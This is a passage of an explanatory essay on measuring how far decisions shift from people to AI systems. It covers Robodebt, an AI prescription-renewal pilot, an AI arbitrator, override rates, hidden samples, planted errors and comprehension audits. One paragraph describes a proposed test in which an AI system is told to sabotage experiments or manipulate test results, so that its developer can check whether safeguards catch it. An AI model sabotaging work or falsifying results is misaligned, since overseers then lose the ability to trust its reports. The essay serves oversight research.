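Before the scheme, officials who noticed a mismatch would usually investigate, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The government passed much of this work to the people it was accusing, who had to find payslips that could be years old, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Although the law required the government to establish that a debt existed, in practice a person who did nothing owed the amount calculated from the average.

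People could appeal, first to the department and then to a tribunal. In 2017 the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in a higher court, so no judge made a decision that would have bound the department in other cases. Even when someone won an appeal, the system continued to send the same kind of demand to other people.

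In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later agreed to refund the money. The court approved a settlement in 2021 and recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

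Subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures, and benefit claimants assessed by Robodebt, often knew that the figures were wrong. The figures were still enforced because the rules, or the officials applying them, treated a system's output as correct until the accused person disproved it, and many lacked the records, time and money to do so. Shifting the burden of proof can therefore give a machine real authority even if everyone's formal powers stay the same. It can also return authority to people. If officials had treated each Robodebt mismatch as a reason to investigate, the same arithmetic would have done little harm.

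### An AI that renews prescriptions

Some recent rules openly give machines a role in decisions. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state has an office that can temporarily relax rules so that companies can test AI under supervision.

The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, but excludes painkillers that carry a risk of abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The system can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It asks the patient about symptoms and side effects, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Under the terms announced at the launch, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class by itself.

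Within these limits, a pharmacist can act on the machine's renewal as on a doctor's. If the machine refuses a renewal, the patient can go to a doctor, who can still write the prescription. Mistaken approvals are harder to catch, because a patient who gets a renewal that a careful doctor would have refused has no reason to appeal and may not learn of the mistake until the medicine causes harm. Checking a random sample of approvals would find more of these errors than waiting for complaints.

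In the best-known result, which comes from outside the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is evidence of general competence, but urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines, and the system and the doctors can agree and both be wrong. The 250 reviewed renewals are more relevant, although they cannot rule out rare errors. If the doctors found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%.

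### The AI arbitrator and the person who signs

In arbitration, both sides of a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's ruling instead of going to court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator, initially for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it.

The system organises the claims and evidence, and the parties can check whether it has interpreted their arguments correctly. It then analyses the dispute and drafts a ruling. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Despite its name, the AI arbitrator has no authority to decide a case. The question, in the terms of the SCHUFA ruling, is how strongly the human arbitrator draws on the draft.

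Whose judgement counts matters more in arbitration than in most settings because the losing side has little opportunity to appeal. US courts can set aside an arbitration ruling for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Unlike a higher court hearing an ordinary appeal, they generally cannot set it aside on the grounds that the arbitrator misread the contract or got the facts wrong. The parties can agree in advance to let other arbitrators hear an appeal. Otherwise, the human arbitrator's review may be the only real check on the AI system's reasoning.

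The parties chose the procedure, a protection that OQ, Loomis and the Robodebt claimants lacked. Two construction companies with lawyers may sensibly prefer a quick, cheap ruling to a slower and slightly better one. Consent would protect small suppliers less if a large contractor wrote the AI arbitrator into the standard terms it offered them.

The AAA promotes the service as faster and cheaper, but it could show both without revealing who decides the cases. To show who does, it could publish how often its arbitrators change the outcome of a draft and how often they correct errors deliberately placed in test cases.

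## How an institution can measure the shift

A hospital, ministry or firm can study its own use of AI more closely than an outsider can, because it holds the files and can choose which staff see the AI's recommendations. It first needs a unit to count, such as one claim or one scan. It should also log the software version, so that nobody mistakes the effect of an upgrade for a change in how staff work.

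The table lists nine measures, with a way to calculate each one and a way someone could manipulate it to get a flattering figure.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by the machine | Tasks the machine completes ÷ all tasks on a fixed list | Split or merge tasks until the share looks right |
| Share of decisions by stage | Decisions made by staff ÷ all decisions, separately for each stage | Credit staff with everything they approved |
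| Override rate | Recommendations staff reject ÷ recommendations they see | Set a quota, or count trivial edits as overrides |
| Agreement with a hidden sample | Decisions made without the machine that match its unseen recommendation ÷ decisions in the sample | Peek at the recommendation, or put only easy cases in the sample |
| Response to planted errors | Planted errors caught ÷ errors planted | Plant obvious errors, or warn staff which day to expect them |
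| Unaided performance over time | Correct decisions without the machine ÷ decisions tested | Use easier cases each year |
| Disclosure of AI influence | Files that describe the machine's part ÷ decisions it changed | Paste the same sentence into every file |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals, and appeals ÷ decisions | Make appealing harder, or settle strong cases before a ruling |
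| Capacity without the system | Cases that competent staff could decide in a day ÷ cases that arrive | Count people by job title, or hold the test on a quiet day |

### Counting tasks and stages

The share of tasks done by AI is easy to measure but can be misleading. Suppose staff complete 100 tasks a day, and a new AI system adds 300 summaries that nobody would otherwise have written. The AI's share is now 75%, although the staff do everything they did before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" for this reason, because AI changes which work a company does. An institution can reduce the problem by listing its tasks before the system arrives and reporting new kinds of task separately.

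OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Counting hours this way doesn't reliably measure how much work has shifted to AI, because an agent can spend hours on something a person would have finished in minutes or decided to skip. OpenAI also warns that the easiest figures to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret.

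A breakdown by stage is more informative. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. An office that handles benefit claims could record who collected the documents, who assessed them, who chose the outcome and who sent the letter. It should also record who set the criteria, which Ru counts as part of governing the work. Software could fill in these records from logs, as Anthropic's does for coding sessions, if staff checked a sample of its labels.

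Important doubts can disappear as work passes from one person or system to the next, which Hill calls qualification attrition. For example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the briefing without learning what the analyst was unsure about. This can happen even if each of them does a competent job. Hill offers this as a theory and does not measure it, but an office could do so by listing the important caveats in a sample of original assessments and counting how many reach the person who decides. The length of the briefing would be a poor substitute, since even a short briefing can include every caveat, and readers can miss caveats in a long one.

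### A claims office with a 2% override rate

The override rate is popular because the software logs it automatically. Suppose an office approves or refuses 10,500 claims. For 10,000 of them, officers see the machine's recommendation before deciding, and they reject it 200 times, an override rate of 2%. A manager could take this as a sign that the machine is nearly always right or that officers accept whatever it recommends.

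To find out which, the office hides the recommendation on the other 500 claims, chosen at random. The machine still makes one, but officers decide without it. Their decisions differ from the hidden recommendation on 75 claims, or 15%. At that rate, officers working alone would have differed from the machine on about 1,500 of the 10,000 claims. They overrode it on only 200, so the machine changed the outcome in about 1,300, or 87% of the potential disagreements:

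share of potential disagreements the machine settled = 1 − (override rate ÷ disagreement rate in the hidden sample) = 1 − (2% ÷ 15%) ≈ 87%

With a sample of 500, the true disagreement rate is probably between about 12% and 18%, which puts the result between about 83% and 89%.

Now compare a second office with the same override rate, where officers honestly agree with the machine.

| | First office | Second office |
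|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Hidden sample: decisions that differ from the recommendation | 75 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Potential disagreements in 10,000 claims | 1,500 | 200 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Outcomes the machine changed | About 1,300 | About none |

Override rates alone can't distinguish these offices. The sample easily does, but it is too small to prove that the machine had no influence in the second office. The disagreement rate there could be as high as about 3.6%, and the machine would then have settled up to 45% of a much smaller number of disagreements.

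The calculation assumes that officers take the same care with and without the machine. If they work harder when they know they are alone, the sample reflects their best work rather than their usual work. It also assumes that officers override the machine only when they would have decided differently on their own. If some officers reject recommendations out of irritation, fewer of the 200 overrides belong to the 1,500 potential disagreements, and the machine's recommendation stood in more than 87% of them.

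Officers can also be inconsistent. If the machine always recommended what most officers would decide, and each officer departed from this at random on 15% of claims, the hidden sample would look the same. But the machine would be removing random variation instead of displacing anyone's considered view. The office can test for this by having two officers separately decide some of the hidden claims. If the variation is random, they will disagree on about 26% of those claims (2 × 15% × 85%).

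The 87% measures influence, which may be good or bad. To find out which, the office could have a panel judge the 75 disputed claims without knowing which decision came from the machine. Suppose the panel sides with the machine on 60 and with the officer on 15. Among the 1,500 potential disagreements, the machine would be right in about 1,200 and the officers in about 300. Since officers overrode the machine only 200 times, it must have prevented at least 1,000 of their mistakes and caused at least 100 that they would have avoided working alone.

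### Finding out whether staff catch errors

The override rate is more useful once an office knows how often the machine is wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and officers override 2%, they catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every override is correct.

The office can test whether officers check the AI's recommendations by inserting some that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. It must also count how often they reject correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. If officers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 80%. That is precise enough to detect widespread rubber-stamping but not to rank individual officers.

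Planted errors may differ from real ones. A trainer who changes a date of birth creates an error that any careful reader can see, but a real system may misread a complicated rule in a plausible way. Reusing the system's past errors is more realistic. Planting many errors in a short period may also make officers more alert than usual.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harsher test for companies that use AI to develop AI. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results in a protected copy of its working environment, then measure the share of these actions that its safeguards detect. The result would show whether the safeguards can catch sabotage, but not how often an AI system would attempt it without being told to.

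### Whether people could do the work alone

The office should regularly test officers on claims with known answers while the machine is off. Comparing real claims from spring and autumn could mislead, because the claims may have changed as well as the officers, just as the patients may have changed as well as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study. Using a bank of old claims of similar difficulty would avoid this. With 200 test decisions a quarter and accuracy near 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a single fall to 82% could easily be chance. Several falls in a row would be stronger evidence of a real decline.

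For work that has no answer key, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something like an oral examination at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a finished piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible must then explain, without using AI, how it works, why they designed it that way and what they found. Nobody has to know everything, but someone on the team must understand each important part. If nobody understands one of these parts, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap.

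A team could cram for such an audit, so Bodkin and colleagues would give short notice and have auditors use records from when the team approved the work to judge what it understood then. They also want auditors to ask follow-up questions, which are harder to rehearse.

If a fraction f of work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Even after 22 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The method has no track record yet, so it is unclear whether two auditors would usually give the same grade. A claims office could try a much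 quicker version, in which a colleague picks a recent refusal and asks the officer to explain it without opening the software.

Test results also help the office estimate what would happen if the system stopped. Suppose that 25 of its 40 officers pass the unaided test and can each decide 12 claims a day, or 300 in total. If 500 claims arrive each day, the office has 60% of the capacity it needs, and the backlog would grow by 200 claims a day. Switching the system off for a day would reveal problems that this calculation leaves out, such as records that officers can open only through the AI software.

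The number of staff is a poor substitute for this measure. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many researchers AI companies employ, since fewer people may mean less capacity for oversight. But they note that this number could stay high or rise while AI takes over, because people become more valuable in the tasks that AI cannot yet do. An office could keep all 40 officers while the number who can decide a claim alone falls from 40 to 25.

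### What staff disclose and what claimants challenge

In the first claims office, the machine changed about 1,300 outcomes. If the officers' notes mention the machine in only 130 files, the officers disclosed its influence in at most 10% of the decisions it changed. In the Greenfields trial, the analysts rarely mentioned the agent.

Specific questions are harder to answer with a stock sentence. For important decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made recommendations they adopted with little change, or raised a risk that altered the decision. People could answer when they sign, while they still remember. Staff may still understate the AI's part to protect their reputations, so the office should compare these self-reports with its hidden sample.

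Appeals reflect the judgement of the people affected, but only of those who complain. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claimants appeal and 40 win. The reversal rate is 40% of appeals or 0.4% of decisions, and neither figure is the error rate. The office could send a random sample of the 9,900 unchallenged decisions to the same reviewers, without telling them which decisions claimants had appealed. If they would reverse 3% of the sample, about 300 of the unchallenged decisions are wrong. Reviewers should reach a view before they see the machine's recommendation, or it may influence the appeal as well as the original decision.

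Some machine judgements have no appeal process. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *How should AI knowledge be governed?* that a student who disagrees with a teacher's assessment can ask another teacher to review it, and the first teacher is responsible for correcting any mistake. A student can also check an AI tutor's verdict in a textbook, but nobody has a duty to correct the tutor. An institution should therefore report which of its AI-assisted decisions people can appeal, because a system without appeals will show no reversals even if its decisions are wrong.

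### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which rates tasks by how much human involvement they call for. At the lowest of its five levels, AI does the whole task. At the middle level, a person and an AI system are equal partners, and at the highest, AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. For the study, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI experts judged what the technology could do.

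The scale is useful because it includes what workers want. A hospital could ask radiologists which level they prefer for each task and see where its plans conflict with their answers. But a preferred or feasible level is weak evidence of who controls the outcome. Officers in the first claims office might describe their work as an equal partnership because they and the machine both assess every claim, even though the machine settles 87% of the potential disagreements. An institution could use the scale to set a goal and a hidden sample to check whether it has met that goal.

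### Tracking the automation of AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, from test scores and spending on computing to lists of the actions AI systems may take without approval. They recommend reading several metrics together. For example, if AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increase, that is more worrying than either change alone.

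To track defects, an institution would record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI work, what went wrong, how serious it was and when someone noticed. But staff who check less will find fewer defects, so the measured defect rate can fall because oversight got worse. Thoroughly reviewing a fixed, random share of the work would prevent this.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The research group calls its ratings "quite subjective" and asks readers to point out tasks it missed. But its list is much more specific than the standard US database of occupations, in which one task for a computer scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

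According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic used this scale to report that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Epoch AI says that at this level AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that the person can do this without understanding the work. A task would get the same rating whether a researcher studied the result for a day or approved it after a glance.

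OpenAI also reports that, over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can intervene because they understand the code or only because the result looks wrong. They also note that neither company has said what value of its metrics would lead it to limit automation.

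Anthropic (2025) took a broader approach in an earlier study of its own workplace, combining a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and records of how staff used Claude Code. Other institutions could do the same and compare what staff report with what the logs record. If staff say they check everything but the logs show approvals within seconds, managers can investigate how that work is being reviewed.

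### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments publish some of this information. Public bodies that follow the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard describe a tool's purpose, its role in decisions, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but by January 2025 the public register contained only 33 records. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and those for 2024 listed more than 1,700. Under rules the White House issued in April 2025, a use counts as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

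These registers help people find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but they mostly describe how a process should work. Both claims offices could truthfully write that an officer makes the final decision. The American test comes closer to measuring control, but an agency cannot know whether a recommendation is the principal basis for its decisions without a comparison such as the hidden sample. The registers would be much more informative if each entry also included the override rate, the disagreement rate in a hidden sample and the results of appeals.

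### Why a single index needs a unit

A manager with nine measures may want to combine them into one score. *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (Kapusta, 2025) offers a simple score for authority that runs from 0 (full AI authority) to 1 (full human authority). It assigns 0.9 to ethical decisions, 0.6 to medical diagnosis, 0.3 to financial analysis and 0.1 to data processing. Kapusta describes these values as arbitrarily selected. They illustrate how authority might be divided and are not measurements from any workplace.

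The larger problem is that the scores have no defined unit. A score of 0.6 for diagnosis could mean that doctors do 60% of the work, that they make 60% of the diagnoses, or that they prevail in 60% of disagreements. A hospital could reach 60% on one of these measures and fall far short on the others.

These scores can differ widely, as they do in the first claims office. Officers sign every decision, so they score 1 for signing. If they do a quarter of the tasks, their task score is 0.25. Their judgement prevails in about 13% of potential disagreements, so they score 0.13 there. The average of the three is 0.46, which doesn't correspond to anything that happens in the office. The average would still be 0.46 if officers took on more routine tasks, raising their task score to 0.38, and stopped overriding the machine altogether.

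Productivity figures can be just as unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much "productivity uplift" would double the pace of AI progress. Redwood estimates that people would have to work about five times faster, but has to guess whether Anthropic means that kind of speed-up. A single number can work well if it is clearly defined, for example as "the share of potential disagreements in which the officer's decision stood".

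### Costs and fairness to staff and claimants

Hiding a good recommendation can harm the people whose cases are in the sample. On the panel's figures, officers working alone would wrongly decide 60 claims that the machine would get right, and correctly decide 15 that it would get wrong, so the 500 claimants would receive 45 more wrong decisions. The office can prevent most of this harm by having officers record a decision, then showing them the recommendation and letting them revise the decision before it takes effect. The office can still use the first decision for the measurement. If this takes 15 extra minutes per claim, the sample adds 125 hours of work. In urgent medical care, where even a short delay could matter, a hospital should use past cases instead.

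A smaller sample costs less and may be enough. With 100 hidden claims instead of 500, the estimate of 87% would have a range from about 75% to 91%, but the office would still know that the machine has a great deal of influence.

Staff should know that the office will plant errors during the year, but not when. The office can explain why in advance and agree on who will see the results. It must intercept every planted error before it affects a claimant. Announcing the tests may make staff more careful. Bodkin and colleagues expect this because people in experiments checked machines more when they felt accountable. The extra care is a benefit if the tests are permanent, but if they last only a month, the results will make ordinary checking look better than it is.

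Punishing people for poor results would encourage them to hide what they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues want failed audits to affect the work but not an individual's performance review. A hospital could not always follow this rule, since it must act if a doctor proves unsafe, but it could reserve such action for serious cases and say so in advance.

Detailed logs can also be used to monitor employees. Chan and colleagues suggest software that would use AI to classify what is on researchers' screens and record how they divide their time, though they acknowledge the privacy concerns. An office rarely needs that much detail to answer the questions in this section. It can report results by team, delete individual records after checking them, and remove claimants' names and medical details from test cases. Even the average for a team of three may reveal how one person performed, so combining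 several teams may be better.

### A minimum set and a fuller one

A small charity cannot run the same programme as a national benefits agency. The table suggests what each could reasonably do.

| | Small body | Large body |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and permissions | One page listing what the machine does and may do without approval | Share of tasks and decisions by stage, by department and software version |
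| Influence on decisions | Override rate and 100 hidden cases a year | Override rate and 500 hidden cases a quarter, with disputed cases sent to a panel |
| Catching errors | A review of mistakes that came to light | Planted errors, plus a thorough review of a random share of the work |
| Skill and capacity | One day a quarter without the system | Regular unaided tests, a shutdown exercise and independent comprehension audits |
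| Disclosure | A note in the file when AI shaped the decision | Specific questions at sign-off, compared with the hidden sample |
| Appeals | Number of appeals and reversals | The same, plus a review of random decisions that nobody appealed |

These records could also help the hospital or the agency show that human involvement is meaningful where the law requires it. Both should decide in advance which results would lead to a change. The hospital might schedule more unaided sessions if detection without AI fell for three quarters in a row, and the agency might stop reviewing a category of simple cases if officers never improved on the machine's decisions in that category.

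The same measures can track a shift of judgement back to people. Suppose the first claims office tells officers to form their own view before they look at the recommendation, and overrides rise from 2% to 7.5%. The recommendation now stands in half of the potential disagreements, down from 87%. But if the panel was right, officers' own decisions were better in only about 300 of those 1,500 cases. In that case, if the 750 overrides restore what officers would have decided alone, at least 450 of them replace a right answer with a wrong one. The office would need to help officers choose which recommendations to reject before it encouraged them to reject more.
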